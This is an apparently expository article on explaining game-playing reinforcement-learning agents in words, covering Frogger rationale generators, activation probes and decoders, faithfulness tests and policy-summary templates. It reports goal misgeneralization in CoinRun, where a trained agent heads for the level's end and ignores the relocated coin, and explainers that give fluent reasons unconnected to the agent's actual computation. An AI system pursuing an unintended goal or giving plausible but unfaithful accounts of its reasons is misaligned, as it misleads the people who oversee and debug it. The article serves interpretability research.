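# Explaining game-playing agents in words: rationales written from behavior and explanations read from activations

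## What it takes to explain a game agent's move

A game-playing agent is a computer program that chooses moves in a game. Many such agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which the program plays, the game returns a numerical reward, and a training procedure adjusts the program to collect more reward over time. Many of the strongest agents run on neural networks, which take in a position and output a move but no reason for it. Explaining the move in words therefore requires another system, and researchers have built two broad kinds. One composes a reason from the situation and the move, much as a spectator would. The other translates the numbers inside the network into language. Most of the difficulty is that either kind can produce an explanation that reads well but is false of the agent.

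### One small game

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) includes calculations on an open grid, with an agent on one square and a goal on another. A grid of this kind is enough to define the terms that *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sets out for the field.

The state describes the game at one moment, which here means the row and column of the agent and of the goal. The actions are up, down, left and right. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for anything else. A policy, written π, is the rule that picks an action in each state or gives each action a probability. The Q-value of an action, Q(s, a), is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a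 discount factor γ. If the goal is two squares to the agent's right and γ is 0.9, moving right brings the reward on the second move, so its Q-value is 0.9. Moving up delays the reward until the fourth move, so its Q-value is 0.9³, about 0.73. An agent that takes the action with the highest Q-value moves right.

On a grid this small, a table could list every Q-value, and anyone could look up why the agent chose "right". A neural network replaces the table with layers of arithmetic. It takes in the coordinates (or the pixels of a screen) and outputs a preference for each action, and the numbers it computes in between are its activations. One activation may represent the horizontal distance to the goal, but it has no label and is one of a great many. A maze-playing network that Ulisse Mini, Peli Grietzer and others studied, described later, has 32,768 activations at a single stage about halfway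 through.

### Two routes from a move to a sentence

A behavior-based explainer receives the game state and the agent's action. In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) trained one on the remarks of people thinking aloud while they played the arcade game Frogger. Its successor in *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019) took as input the game state, the frog's position, the latest action and the number of lives left. Newer systems often give the same kind of input to a general-purpose language model trained on ordinary text rather than on this agent. None of these explainers receives the agent's activations. They write rationales, which are reasons given after the fact in words a human player might use.

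Some systems that explain an agent from its behavior first train a surrogate model, such as a decision tree, to imitate the agent, and then explain the surrogate. The surrogate learns from the agent's states and actions, so the explanation is still based on behavior rather than on the agent's internal workings. Saulières classifies both explanation from observed behavior and explanation through surrogates as model-agnostic, meaning that they treat the agent as a black box.

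An activation-grounded explainer uses a decoder, a language model trained to turn the agent's activations into text or answers to questions. Its training data pair activations with sentences or answers taken from the rules of the game, human commentary or an engine's evaluation. The decoder is not normally given the rest of the computation, which would show which of those activations the later layers use and whether the move would change without them. The decoder also contains its own information about games, and a fluent sentence may come from that information instead of the activations. Readers cannot identify such a sentence, called a confabulation, by its style.

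### Plausibility and faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) draws the standard distinction between plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. The paper's example of plausibility with no guarantee of faithfulness is a text generator trained on human-written explanations, which is how the Frogger system learned. In the paper's hypothetical case, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that has nothing to do with how the model reached it, which may be worse than receiving no explanation.

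Asking people whether an explanation seems right cannot measure its faithfulness, because people who could tell would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Testing whether an explanation helps users doesn't measure faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the model and do better at their task, even though every highlight misstated what the model relied on. They also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation is shorter than the computation it describes, so it must leave something out, and a determined critic will always find an input where it fails. It is more useful to know how faithful an explanation is for a particular agent in particular states.

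*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strict and a loose kind of faithfulness in driving systems that write out their reasoning before they steer. Mechanistic faithfulness, the strict kind, requires that the system use the written reasoning to choose its action, so replacing "keep lane" with "turn right" in the text must make the car turn right. Behavioral faithfulness, the loose kind, requires only that the recorded scene, text and trajectory agree with one another. A mechanistically faithful system will pass every check of that agreement if the judge makes no mistakes, but a system can also pass by writing consistent text and computing its steering without using that text.

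The driving system writes its text before the action, so the text could be a cause. Most game explainers write their rationales after the move, which rules this out. For a game agent, the strict question is therefore whether something the rationale names, such as the goal's position, or the activations that encode it, caused the move.

### Four claims

Explanations of the same move can differ greatly in how much they claim about the agent's actual workings, and the table ranks claims on that basis. The ranking is new, but it combines distinctions that the literature draws separately.

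| Claim | Said of the grid agent that moved right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| It fits the situation | "The goal lies to the right, so this move brings the agent closer." | The goal lies to the left. |
| It predicts the agent | "The agent heads for the goal wherever the goal is." | In new states the agent heads elsewhere. |
| It reports what the network holds | "The network encodes the goal's column." | No readout of the activations recovers the column better than a control does. |
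| It names what the action depends on | "It moved right because the goal was on the right." | Someone moves the goal to the left, and the agent still goes right. |

Checking whether an explanation fits the position requires no access to the agent. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) checks chess commentary by splitting each comment into single assertions and sending the factual ones to chess engines and rule-checking tools. The paper's lead example is a fluent comment that misdescribes the position. Remarks about plans or the coordination of pieces are harder to check because computation alone cannot settle them. A comment that passes is accurate about the board, but the player may have made the move for quite different reasons.

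Asking people to predict an agent's behavior tests an explanation against what the agent does. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behavior on new inputs. In their forward test, people study explained examples and then predict the model's output on new ones. In the counterfactual test, they see an input, its output and an explanation, and predict what the model does after a change to that input. Both tests compare people's accuracy with and without explanations. Across more than 2,100 responses about text and tabular classifiers, only a few of the five explanation methods clearly helped. One method raised accuracy on the tabular data by 11 percentage points, and another raised it on counterfactual tests by 9.5. Users' ratings of explanations did not predict which ones helped them, which is a good reason to distrust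 satisfaction surveys.

Experimenters now often replace the human predictor with a language model, which creates a new problem because the model can often predict correctly without an explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave such models, called simulators, a task description and the class names, but no examples or explanations. On several datasets the simulators still matched the classifier more than 70% of the time, although always giving the correct label would have scored 50%. They appeared to solve the task themselves and guess that the classifier did the same. The same problem arises in games, since a language model that can recognize good chess moves will predict many of a strong engine's moves regardless of the explanation.

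A claim that an agent's action depends on some factor needs to be tested with an intervention, which means deliberately changing that factor to see whether the action changes too. For game agents, the evaluation in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) turns a statement such as "the model attacks zombies because its health is high" into an edit to the game state and a prediction of how the agent will act afterwards. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) apply the rule that a language model explaining its own answer should mention an inserted factor if, and only if, inserting it changed the answer. The "only if" is needed because an explainer could otherwise always include the true cause by listing everything on the screen.

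A claim in this ranking does not necessarily imply the ones before it. For example, a network may encode the goal's column while its policy ignores that information, in which case an accurate report of what the network encodes would not help predict the agent's moves.

### The coin at the right-hand end

CoinRun is a side-scrolling video game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 randomly generated levels. The layouts varied, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 for getting the coin. The trained agent ran to the end of the level and got the coin, so it had learned either to go to the coin or to go right.

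No amount of watching it in those levels can settle which. By the ordinary rule for updating on evidence,

P(coin | episodes) / P(right | episodes) = [P(episodes | coin) / P(episodes | right)] × [P(coin) / P(right)].

When both goals call for the same moves, the first fraction on the right-hand side is 1, so watching more episodes doesn't change the odds. An observer who says the agent wants the coin is therefore relying on a prior belief about what games are for.

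Moving the coin shows whether the agent is pursuing the coin or the end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin at random places, the agent generally ignored it and continued to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, a term Rohin Shah proposed, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in the new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the result. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) considers an agent that heads for the end of the level even when the coin is directly in front of it, and concludes that getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behavior. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

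Success rates alone would not have shown whether the agent was seeking the coin. In a later rerun, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent picked up the displaced coin in 59% of levels, but a script that only moved rightward, with or without a jump, picked it up in 55.5%, since the coin often lies along the way. The agent's skill at avoiding lava and monsters could account for the difference. An agent that is seeking the coin may also miss it through incompetence. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) therefore also scores its agents on the substitute goal in what it calls distinguishing levels, where the two goals require different behavior.

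"Go to the wall" is another possible explanation for the agent's moves, besides "go right". Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, and all 114 times that the agent reached it, it kept moving right and passed through. The training method also gives the network a second output, the critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. This estimate peaked when the agent stood at the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. The moves and the estimates come from one network with shared early layers, but "go to the wall" fits only the estimates.

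A rationale generator given ordinary levels would presumably write "I am going for the coin". The sentence fits the screen, convinces the reader and predicts every move in levels like those in the training set. Its error shows only in a level where another explanation predicts different moves, and the test designer has to think of that explanation first.

### Present in the network, used by the network

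The problem remains when we read the activations. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to read one property, such as the position of the coin, from the activations. If it succeeds on new states, the information can be read from them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, list the reasons why this does not show that the network uses the information. The probe may have learned to detect something that is only correlated with the coin's position. Later layers may not use the information, which can be left over from earlier processing. A powerful enough probe may also compute the position itself; one check is to train the same probe on random labels and compare its performance with that on the real ones. A failed probe does not show that the information is absent either, since the probe may have been too weak.

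To test for use, the experimenter has to change something. In amnesic probing, the experimenter takes the direction w along which the probe reads the property and subtracts that component from the activations h:

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w.

If the behavior changes after the subtraction, the network was probably relying on the information removed, though an imprecise subtraction can also damage other information. If the behavior doesn't change, the network may have a second copy of that information elsewhere.

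The features a probe reads from a language model's activations can differ greatly from those the model uses to answer. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke the activations behind true-or-false answers into thousands of features. They ranked the features by their weight in a truth probe and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The two top-100 lists shared 12 entries. Deleting features on both lists flipped up to 27% of answers, against 6% for features that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for random ones. On held-out statements the gap was smaller, 12% against 8.5%, so the probe-only features also affected the answers.

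In the maze network, information about the cheese's location does affect the agent's moves. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained with cheese always near the top-right corner. With the cheese elsewhere, the agent sometimes went for it and sometimes for the corner. The team inspected one layer and found that 11 of its 128 channels tracked the cheese. They then replaced the activations in those channels with ones recorded in a different maze. This changed the agent's most likely move at the fork between the cheese and the corner in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. So the channels influence the agent's moves, mostly through the cheese's location. Moving the actual cheese steered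 the agent more effectively, which suggests that other parts of the network track it too.

A decoder that writes sentences has the same limit as a probe. Barez and colleagues say explicitly that methods that put activations into words show what someone can decode, not what the model uses. "The engine sees a threat to its king" can be a correct reading of a chess network that would have played the same move without the threat. Testing whether the threat affected the move requires changing the activations themselves, as *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does with the plan inside an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

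## Frogger: rationales learned from people thinking aloud

In the arcade game Frogger, the player moves a frog up the screen, first across lanes of traffic and then across a river on floating logs. Upol Ehsan, Brent Harrison, Mark Riedl and their colleagues, most of them at the Georgia Institute of Technology, chose the game in 2017 because people can easily explain their moves in it, while a program's moves are hard to understand. A program can learn Frogger fairly easily, but they pointed out that reinforcement learning does not learn it the way people do, so ordinary users can't be expected to know why the program makes a given move. The team collected what people said while playing and trained a network to write similar sentences for any move. Their 2017 and 2019 papers began the work on learned rationales for game agents, and the team acknowledged in them that a rationale guarantees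 little.

### Twelve players and a grammar

For the 2017 paper, twelve people on three continents recorded themselves playing Frogger and thinking aloud. They had a service transcribe the recordings, then matched their remarks to particular moves, which produced 225 pairs of a move and a reason. That is very little data for training a neural network, so the team wrote a grammar, a set of rules that generates sentences like the players' from events in the game. The choice of rule depends on the state before the move (s₁), the action (a) and the state after it (s₂). A state consists of the frog's coordinates and the board's layout.

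The grammar also made the output easier to evaluate. Two people can correctly explain the same jump in different words, so there is no single correct sentence to compare the output with. Each sentence from the grammar comes with the rule that produced it, so the team could check whether the network's sentence fit the right rule.

The network was an encoder-decoder, a design then common in machine translation. The encoder reads the input as a string of symbols and condenses it into numbers, and the decoder uses those numbers to write a sentence word by word. This decoder differs from the activation decoders introduced earlier because the numbers it works from are the encoder's summary of the board, not activations from inside the agent.

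On each of three maps, the team generated a sentence for every possible combination of s₁, a and s₂, and held back a fifth of the examples under each rule for testing. They copied the remaining examples until every rule had 1,000, then blanked out 30% of the map's rows at random to discourage memorizing. For each output, they used BLEU, a score for overlap in wording, to find the closest sentence the grammar could generate. The output counted as correct if that sentence's rule matched the rule behind the test example.

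| Obstacles on the map | Network | Always the most common rule | Random sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.777 | 0.168 | 0.00 |
| 50% | 0.687 | 0.204 | 0.00 |
| 75% | 0.80 | 0.178 | 0.00 |

The network beat both baselines easily, but accuracy here means agreement with rules the researchers wrote, on maps the network had trained on. The team also discarded outputs with a BLEU score below 0.7 and did not say whether discarded sentences counted as errors. If they didn't, the figures cover only the network's better-formed sentences.

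For faithfulness, it matters more that no agent took part in this test. "Every possible combination" includes moves that no sensible player would make, and the network learned a reason for those too. In symbols, the rationale is

r = g(s₁, a, s₂),

and the policy π appears nowhere in the formula. Suppose that a well-trained agent and one that presses buttons at random both happen to jump left on the same board. The generator receives the same input for both, so it has no basis for explaining them differently. An accuracy of 0.80 therefore supports only the most modest of the four claims, that the rationale fits the situation.

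### Three robots, one set of moves

To test whether people liked the rationales, the team recruited 53 adults online and asked them to imagine being stuck inside a protective dome, relying on robots to fetch their food. Each participant watched six videos of Frogger with new graphics, three in which the robots succeeded and three in which they failed. The robots made identical moves and differed only in the messages they gave. One gave rationales from the network, another announced its action, for example "I will move right", and the third displayed utility values, which are numbers rating the available actions.

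Participants found the rationales most satisfying, followed by the announcements and then the numbers, and all three differences were statistically significant. Some wrote that the rationales let them "get into" the robot's mind, and one said the robot felt like a friend. The few who preferred the announcing robot complained that the one giving rationales "talks too much".

The robots made identical moves, so only the wording can account for these rankings, and anyone who concluded that the talkative robot was more capable was mistaken. People also ranked lowest the output that was most informative about the mechanism, a bare list of numbers. An agent that takes the action with the highest value decides by exactly such numbers. People had good reason to dislike the list, since a layperson can't learn anything about cars or boulders from it, but their satisfaction clearly did not track how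 close an explanation was to the decision.

Ehsan and colleagues proposed a future experiment that would gradually add error to the rationales to see when people's confidence and rapport begin to suffer. The next paper instead aimed to improve the rationales.

### Ten seconds to say why

*Automated Rationale Generation* used players' own words instead of the grammar. Sixty people played a modified Frogger online and gave more than 2,000 reasons for their moves. After every move, the game paused for ten seconds and turned on the microphone so the player could explain the move, though players could take more or less time. Speech recognition turned their explanations into text, which they could correct immediately or later, while stepping through a replay of the game. A "redo" button let them reuse a reason when they repeated a move, because 14 people who tried an early version had often repeated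 the same explanation.

The pause ties each remark to one board and one move. It also means that every sentence in the training data is a reason a player gave after the fact, when prompted.

The new network was again an encoder-decoder, this time built from gated recurrent units (GRUs), a component for processing sequences that suited the small amount of data. The team trained two versions. The focused-view generator received a 7×7 window of squares around the frog. The complete-view generator received the whole board, but each square had a 20% chance of being blank, to keep the network from learning coincidental patterns. The team expected the focused view to produce short remarks about the next step and the complete view to produce longer ones about what lay ahead. Because the versions differ in both noise and view, differences in their results can't be attributed to the view alone.

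In both papers, the agent's "internal state" that is translated into language is the board, written as a string in which each symbol stands for whatever occupies one square, such as a car or a log. It is internal only in the sense that the program stores the game in this form, and translating it does not involve reading the agent's computation. The agent in the 2019 paper used tabular Q-learning, which keeps its Q-values in a table, so it had no activations to read. The closest thing to its reasoning was its Q-values for the current situation, which the generator did not receive. The paper presents this as a strength, because the same method works for any agent whose states and actions can be written as strings.

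### Who moved the frog

In the first of two studies in *Automated Rationale Generation*, 128 people rated rationales. Half judged the focused-view generator and half the complete-view one. Everyone watched five short videos, each showing one move with three rationales beside it. The three were the generator's rationale, a random sentence from the players' remarks, and an "exemplary" remark that three researchers had agreed was the best for that move. Participants rated on five-point scales how far each rationale made them confident in the agent's ability, looked human, justified the action and helped them understand why the agent behaved as it did.

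Both generators scored well above the random sentences on all four scales, and the exemplary remarks scored above both generators. The random baseline was low, as the authors admitted, and beating it mainly showed that the output was not nonsense. The complete-view rationales did better overall than the focused-view ones. The exemplary remarks received lower ratings in the group that saw them beside complete-view rationales, probably because people were comparing the three sentences on the screen with one another.

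The moves in the videos came from human players, and the team fed those moves to the generators to obtain the rationales. So when participants agreed that a rationale had helped them understand "why the agent behaved as it did", they were judging an explanation of a person's decision, not an agent's. The study shows that the generators write convincing reasons for five moves that a person found sensible. A trained agent also makes moves that no person would, and neither Frogger paper tested the rationales on those.

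The participants' comments help to explain the scores. Some judged a rationale by whether it matched their own thinking, with one asking, "Are these the same reasons I would [give] for this action?" Others checked it against the screen. One had very low confidence in the random and focused-view rationales because they mentioned objects that were not there or got the order of events wrong. The focused-view generator may have been prone to mentioning absent objects because it learned from players who could see the entire screen. Some of their remarks would have been about things outside the window, so the generator had to learn to produce remarks about things it could not see.

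### A reason from outside the window

In the second study, 65 other people compared the two generators directly, using the same rationales. They chose which one gave them more confidence in the agent, and which one they would want explanations from if a companion robot had made a mistake or done something unexpected.

| Question | Focused view | Complete view |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the agent | 15 | 48 |
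| After a mistake | 17 | 46 |
| After an unexpected action | 18 | 45 |

Participants preferred the complete-view rationales by a wide margin each time. They said the agent with these rationales seemed to think ahead and take in the whole scene, whereas the other agent thought "more simply" and was "prone to mistakes". Both sets of rationales accompanied the same moves, so participants were judging the agent's competence by the prose style of its explainer.

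The Q-learning agent, however, had learned to play effectively with only a limited window around the frog, which is why the team built the focused view. The complete-view generator could mention things the agent never received as input. In *Human-centered Explainable AI*, a retrospective on the project, Ehsan and Riedl (2020) wrote that they had expected the complete view to "use state information that the algorithm is not considering".

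In one published sample, the frog moves left while on the river. The focused-view rationale is that it moved left to jump onto the next log. The complete-view rationale is richer and includes a forecast that "the logs and top or not going to reach me in time" (the errors are the speech recognizer's). It also includes a contingency plan, which is to jump off if the frog's log drifts to the right of the screen.

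Suppose that the Q-learning agent had made this move, with the upper logs more than three rows away. The agent's input is w(s), the 7×7 window around the frog in state s, and it picks the action a with the highest Q(w(s), a). If the upper logs were deleted or moved elsewhere outside the window, w(s) and every Q-value would stay the same, and the agent would still move left. The rationale "Because the logs at the top will not reach me in time" therefore fails the intervention test, and we can tell without running it. The same sentence might have been true for the person who actually made the move, who could see the upper logs.

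The plan to jump off later has a different problem, which is that a Q-learning agent of this kind stores no plans. On its next turn, it looks up the values for whatever the window then contains. Its Q-values do reflect what tended to happen later during training, so it may well jump off when the log nears the edge. The sentence would then predict the behavior correctly but misdescribe what causes it. Someone would have to watch the agent keep playing to find out whether it jumps.

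Ehsan and Riedl also wrote that the focused view "accurately reflects what the agent is considering", which claims too much. The focused view gives the generator the same window that the agent has. This makes it harder to cite a distant log but doesn't reveal which of the nearby cars and logs affected the move. In another sample, the frog moves right. The focused-view rationale is that there were cars to the left and in front, while the complete-view rationale is that the frog wanted to be more centered, to have more time to react to cars from either side. Both are sensible reasons for the move, but the method can't establish which of them, if either, would apply to an agent.

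Several participants nevertheless thought the rationales described the machine's actual reasoning. One preferred the complete view after a mistake because "I could then fix a problem within that reasoning". Another hoped to learn what the agent was planning and catch its errors early. But the Q-learning agent never went through the reasoning given in its rationales, so there was no such reasoning for an engineer to fix.

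### The case for rationales

In 2017 Ehsan and colleagues defined "AI rationalization" as explaining an agent's behavior "as if a human had performed the behavior". They said the explanation need not reflect the agent's true decision process, though it should give some insight into what the agent is doing. In 2019 they changed the name to "rationale generation", partly because "rationalization" suggests making excuses. They also wanted a term that placed agency with the person who interprets the explanation, not the program that produces it.

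They defend rationales by comparing them to the explanations people give each other. People often lack full conscious access to the reasons for their actions and come up with something plausible when asked. Listeners accept this as a rough guide to the speaker's mind, and it works well enough for cooperation. A rationale generator would give a similar rough guide to someone who works beside a machine and has no training in AI, and it is fast enough to run during the task. A strictly accurate explanation of a Q-learning agent might be that the action had the highest Q-value in that state, which would not help most people. They hoped that rationales would bring rapport, confidence and a greater willingness to use such systems, and they advised adding other methods wherever someone needs a deeper or more accurate explanation.

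This argument has considerable merit, but the comparison with people is weaker than it looks. A person's reason, however unreliable, comes from the same mind that chose the action. The Frogger rationale comes from a separate network that learned from other people's remarks and whose only connection to the agent is that it receives the board and the move as input, so it is more like a spectator's guess about a player. People can also answer follow-up questions, but users of the Frogger system could not challenge a rationale or ask for a different one, a limitation acknowledged in the paper.

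A better argument for rationales is that the players and the agent play the same game. A car kills the frog no matter who is playing, so an agent that has learned to score must respond to cars somehow, and "I moved to avoid the car" will often be roughly right. This partly answers a common criticism, reported in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, that any match between an after-the-fact explanation and a system's actual reasoning is a matter of chance. In Frogger the match should be better than chance, because the rules of the game constrain both the explanation and the reasoning.

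But the argument depends on the agent playing well and for ordinary reasons. It is weakest when the agent blunders or does something strange, which is when people most want an explanation. The 2017 paper opens with an operator who needs to know why a robot failed in order to retrain it or report a bug, and two of the three questions in the preference study were about mistakes and surprises. A generator trained on people's explanations of their own sensible moves will tend to give a sensible reason for a blunder too, which could lead the operator to look for the fault in the wrong place.

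Rationales can also help people learn the game, and they don't need to be faithful to do so. A true remark about a chess position can teach a player something even if the program chose its move for other reasons. *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance* (2020) applied rationales to chess and measured how often participants won, how strong their moves were, and how well they thought they had done.

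In *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024), the Frogger group distinguished more firmly between functional understanding, which concerns what an action is for, and mechanistic understanding, which concerns how the system arrived at it. They recommend rationales for functional understanding but say rationales won't help anyone act on mechanistic understanding, for instance when debugging. One remedy they suggest is to let users expand a rationale to see the Q-values. This would show the numbers that determined the move alongside the rationale, but the rationale still wouldn't follow from them.

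### Misleading without intent

The same 2024 study reused the three robots from 2017 and produced an unexpected result. The participants, 96 students from a university AI course and 83 people with no background in AI or programming, imagined themselves as stranded space explorers while the robots crossed a field of boulders and a river of lava. All three robots replayed the same recording of a Q-learning agent's moves. The numerical robot displayed the agent's actual Q-values without identifying them or showing which action each belonged to.

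The team had included the numbers only as a baseline. Yet the AI students ranked the numerical robot as more intelligent than the one that announced its moves, even though they found it harder to understand. One remarked that math had "an aura of intelligence". Many thought they could use the numbers to debug the robot, either now or later. But Q-values show which action the agent rates highest, not how it arrived at that rating, so they are little help in finding the cause of a failure. Among the people without an AI background, some took the numbers as a sign of intelligence because they couldn't understand them.

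Ehsan and Riedl call this kind of effect an explainability pitfall, meaning harm that an explanation does although nobody meant to manipulate the user. The harm can be misplaced trust, an inflated view of what the AI can do, or too much reliance on one form of explanation. The idea first appeared in a preprint, *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021), and then at greater length in a journal article. The article, *Explainability pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2024), contrasts a pitfall with a "dark pattern", a design meant to trick people. Ehsan and Riedl think that good intentions do not excuse the designer, and that a pitfall can become a dark pattern as soon as someone exploits it on purpose, for example when a company displays made-up numbers to win trust.

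Their worked example concerns numbers, but the definition also fits rationales. In the 2024 study, participants described the rationale-giving robot as including them "in its thought process", and some rooted for it because they liked its personality. Its lines included a joke about "biwinning" at life. Ehsan and colleagues report these reactions mostly as points in its favor. But all the robots replayed the same moves, and a separate text generator produced what participants took to be the robot's thought process. If a user relied on this robot more than on the others because of its personality or apparent thought process, that would be a pitfall by Ehsan and Riedl's definition.

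How often this happens is less certain. Across both groups in the 2024 study, the odds of a higher ranking were 5.5 times as great for the rationale-giving robot as for the announcing one. The advantage was clear for the AI students. Among the people without an AI background, who are the intended audience for rationales, the difference was statistically clear only for friendliness, and not for confidence, intelligence, understandability or willingness to give the robot a second chance. *Explain yourself! Effects of Explanations in Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) reported a similar pattern. An online audience rated robots that explained their moves in a game as more human-like and lifelike than robots that only announced them, but not as more competent, and was no more likely to pick them as the winner. Rationales reliably make a machine seem more like a person, but the evidence that they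 make it seem more capable is mixed.

Faithful explanations can still mislead people. The numerical robot accurately displayed the numbers that determined its moves, yet people drew false conclusions from them. The Frogger rationales can lead to the opposite error, because readers understand them easily and may mistake them for a report from inside the agent. A designer therefore has to consider both the information an explanation gives about the agent and what readers will believe after reading it.

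Ehsan and Riedl mainly propose designing for reflection instead of acceptance. In 2020 they had already questioned whether an explanation should always nudge the user to agree. Their example was a system that decides the order in which radiologists see their cases. If such a system can fail and leave an emergency waiting, some skepticism from the radiologist is useful. They later recommended training for designers and users, explanations that take some effort to read, and "what if?" prompts. They offer these as strategies to try and have not tested whether they prevent the harm.

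A user might ask a "what if?" question about a Frogger agent, such as where the frog would have gone if the car on the left had been absent. The rationale generator cannot answer this reliably because it needs a move before it can write a reason, and it doesn't contain the policy that chooses the move. To find the answer, someone has to remove the car and run the agent.

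## Template summaries of a policy and their language-model successors

*Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) presents a method that can answer general questions about an agent, such as "When do you jump?", because it uses a record of what the agent did over many runs. It writes the answers using Boolean logic and a sentence template rather than a neural network. Hayes and Shah wanted people who work beside a robot to be able to question it, and non-experts to be able to diagnose its faults. They applied the method to controllers built from hand-written conditions, tabular reinforcement learning and deep reinforcement learning.

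### From recorded play to a sentence

The designer starts by writing predicates, which are yes-or-no statements about the state, each with an ordinary phrase attached. The program evaluates them at every step of the recorded runs and merges all states that give the same answers into one abstract state. It then counts how often the agent took each action there and which abstract state came next. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, call the resulting model a policy graph. Its estimate of the policy is a simple frequency:

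P(a | s) ≈ (times the agent took action a in abstract state s) / (visits to s).

Users can ask three kinds of question. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022), in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, who adapted the method to teams of robots, set out how the program answers each of them:

- "When do you do X?" The program collects the states in which the agent did X and looks for the shortest description that separates them from the others.
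- "What do you do when Y?" It finds the states that match Y and lists the actions the agent took there.
- "Why didn't you do X?" It looks for the shortest description that is true of the current state and false of the states in which the agent did X.

In a simplified Frogger, for example, the frog walks on land and has a separate jump action. The designer writes three predicates: R, "I am at the river"; L, "a log is in reach", meaning within two squares; and T, "time is short". Each predicate is either true or false, so there are 2³ = 8 possible abstract states.

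| R: at the river | L: log in reach | T: time short | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | jumped |
| yes | yes | no | jumped |
| yes | no | yes | waited |
| yes | no | no | waited |
| no | yes | yes | walked |
| no | yes | no | walked |
| no | no | yes | walked |
| no | no | no | walked |

The agent jumped in two states. With ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", they simplify like this:

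(R ∧ L ∧ T) ∨ (R ∧ L ∧ ¬T) = R ∧ L ∧ (T ∨ ¬T) = R ∧ L.

The frog jumped whether or not time was short, so T drops out. The Quine-McCluskey algorithm, from the 1950s, does this simplification for any number of predicates. It merges terms that differ in a single predicate until no more can be merged, then keeps the smallest set that covers every state on the list. The template fills in the phrases to give "I jump when I am at the river and a log is in reach."

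If the frog is waiting at the river and a user asks why it didn't jump, the shortest difference from the two jumping states is ¬L, so the program answers that no log was in reach. If the frog is on the road with no log nearby, "I was not at the river" and "no log was in reach" are equally short and both distinguish its state from the jumping states, so the answer depends on how the program breaks the tie. A "because" in such an answer marks a difference between two descriptions, and nobody has tested whether that difference caused the frog's behavior.

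### States the agent never visited

Suppose the river had so many logs during the recorded runs that the frog always had one in reach when it stood there. The third and fourth rows of the table are then blank. If the program counts both as states in which the frog doesn't jump, the result is still R ∧ L. But if it can choose either value for each blank row, it will count both as jumps, because all four river states then merge into the single term R. The sentence becomes "I jump when I am at the river", and a frog that followed it would sometimes jump into the water. The recorded runs don't contradict this sentence, but they provide no evidence that the frog jumps when no log is in reach.

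Hayes and Shah's procedure gives the minimizer one list of states that the formula must cover and another of states that it must exclude. Boggess and colleagues kept the two lists in 2022 and filled them from a model that contains only states reached in sampled runs. A combination that never occurred is on neither list, so by the usual convention the minimizer may include or exclude it, depending on which makes the formula shorter. They call their model sound because every transition in it matches at least one decision the robots actually made, but that guarantee doesn't extend to the shortened sentence.

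Assuming that the agent would not act in unvisited states is no safer. The CoinRun agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, so its training runs included no state where the coin was not to its right. With the single predicate "the coin is to my right", a minimizer that fills in this missing state freely gives "I always move right", while one that assumes the agent would not move right in that state gives "I move right when the coin is to my right". The broader sentence was closer to the truth, but the training runs gave no evidence for choosing it over the narrower one.

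An honest summary would need another kind of sentence, such as "I have no record of being at the river without a log in reach". Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, mark uncertainty about a different gap in the record. When robots act independently and share no clock, their logs may not show whether task B came before or after task C. The template then writes that B "may" need to be completed before C. If task A is known to have come before C, the template writes that A "must" be completed first. This is too strong, because the logs show only that A preceded C in the simulated runs, and the robots might have managed C without it.

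### Running the explanation as a policy

Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, identify several limits of the 2017 method. The computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of predicates, because each predicate can appear in a term as true, as false or not at all. Three predicates give 27 possible terms, and twenty give about 3.5 billion. The method accepts only yes-or-no predicates, and it can give the same condition for two different actions. If an action occurs in every possible combination of predicates, the formula reduces to "always" and the method has no condition to report. For this reason, it produced no explanation for two of the team's four tasks, CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) and MountainCar (getting a weak car up a hill). For LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing game, its explanations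 averaged 57 conditions, too many for a listener to keep in mind.

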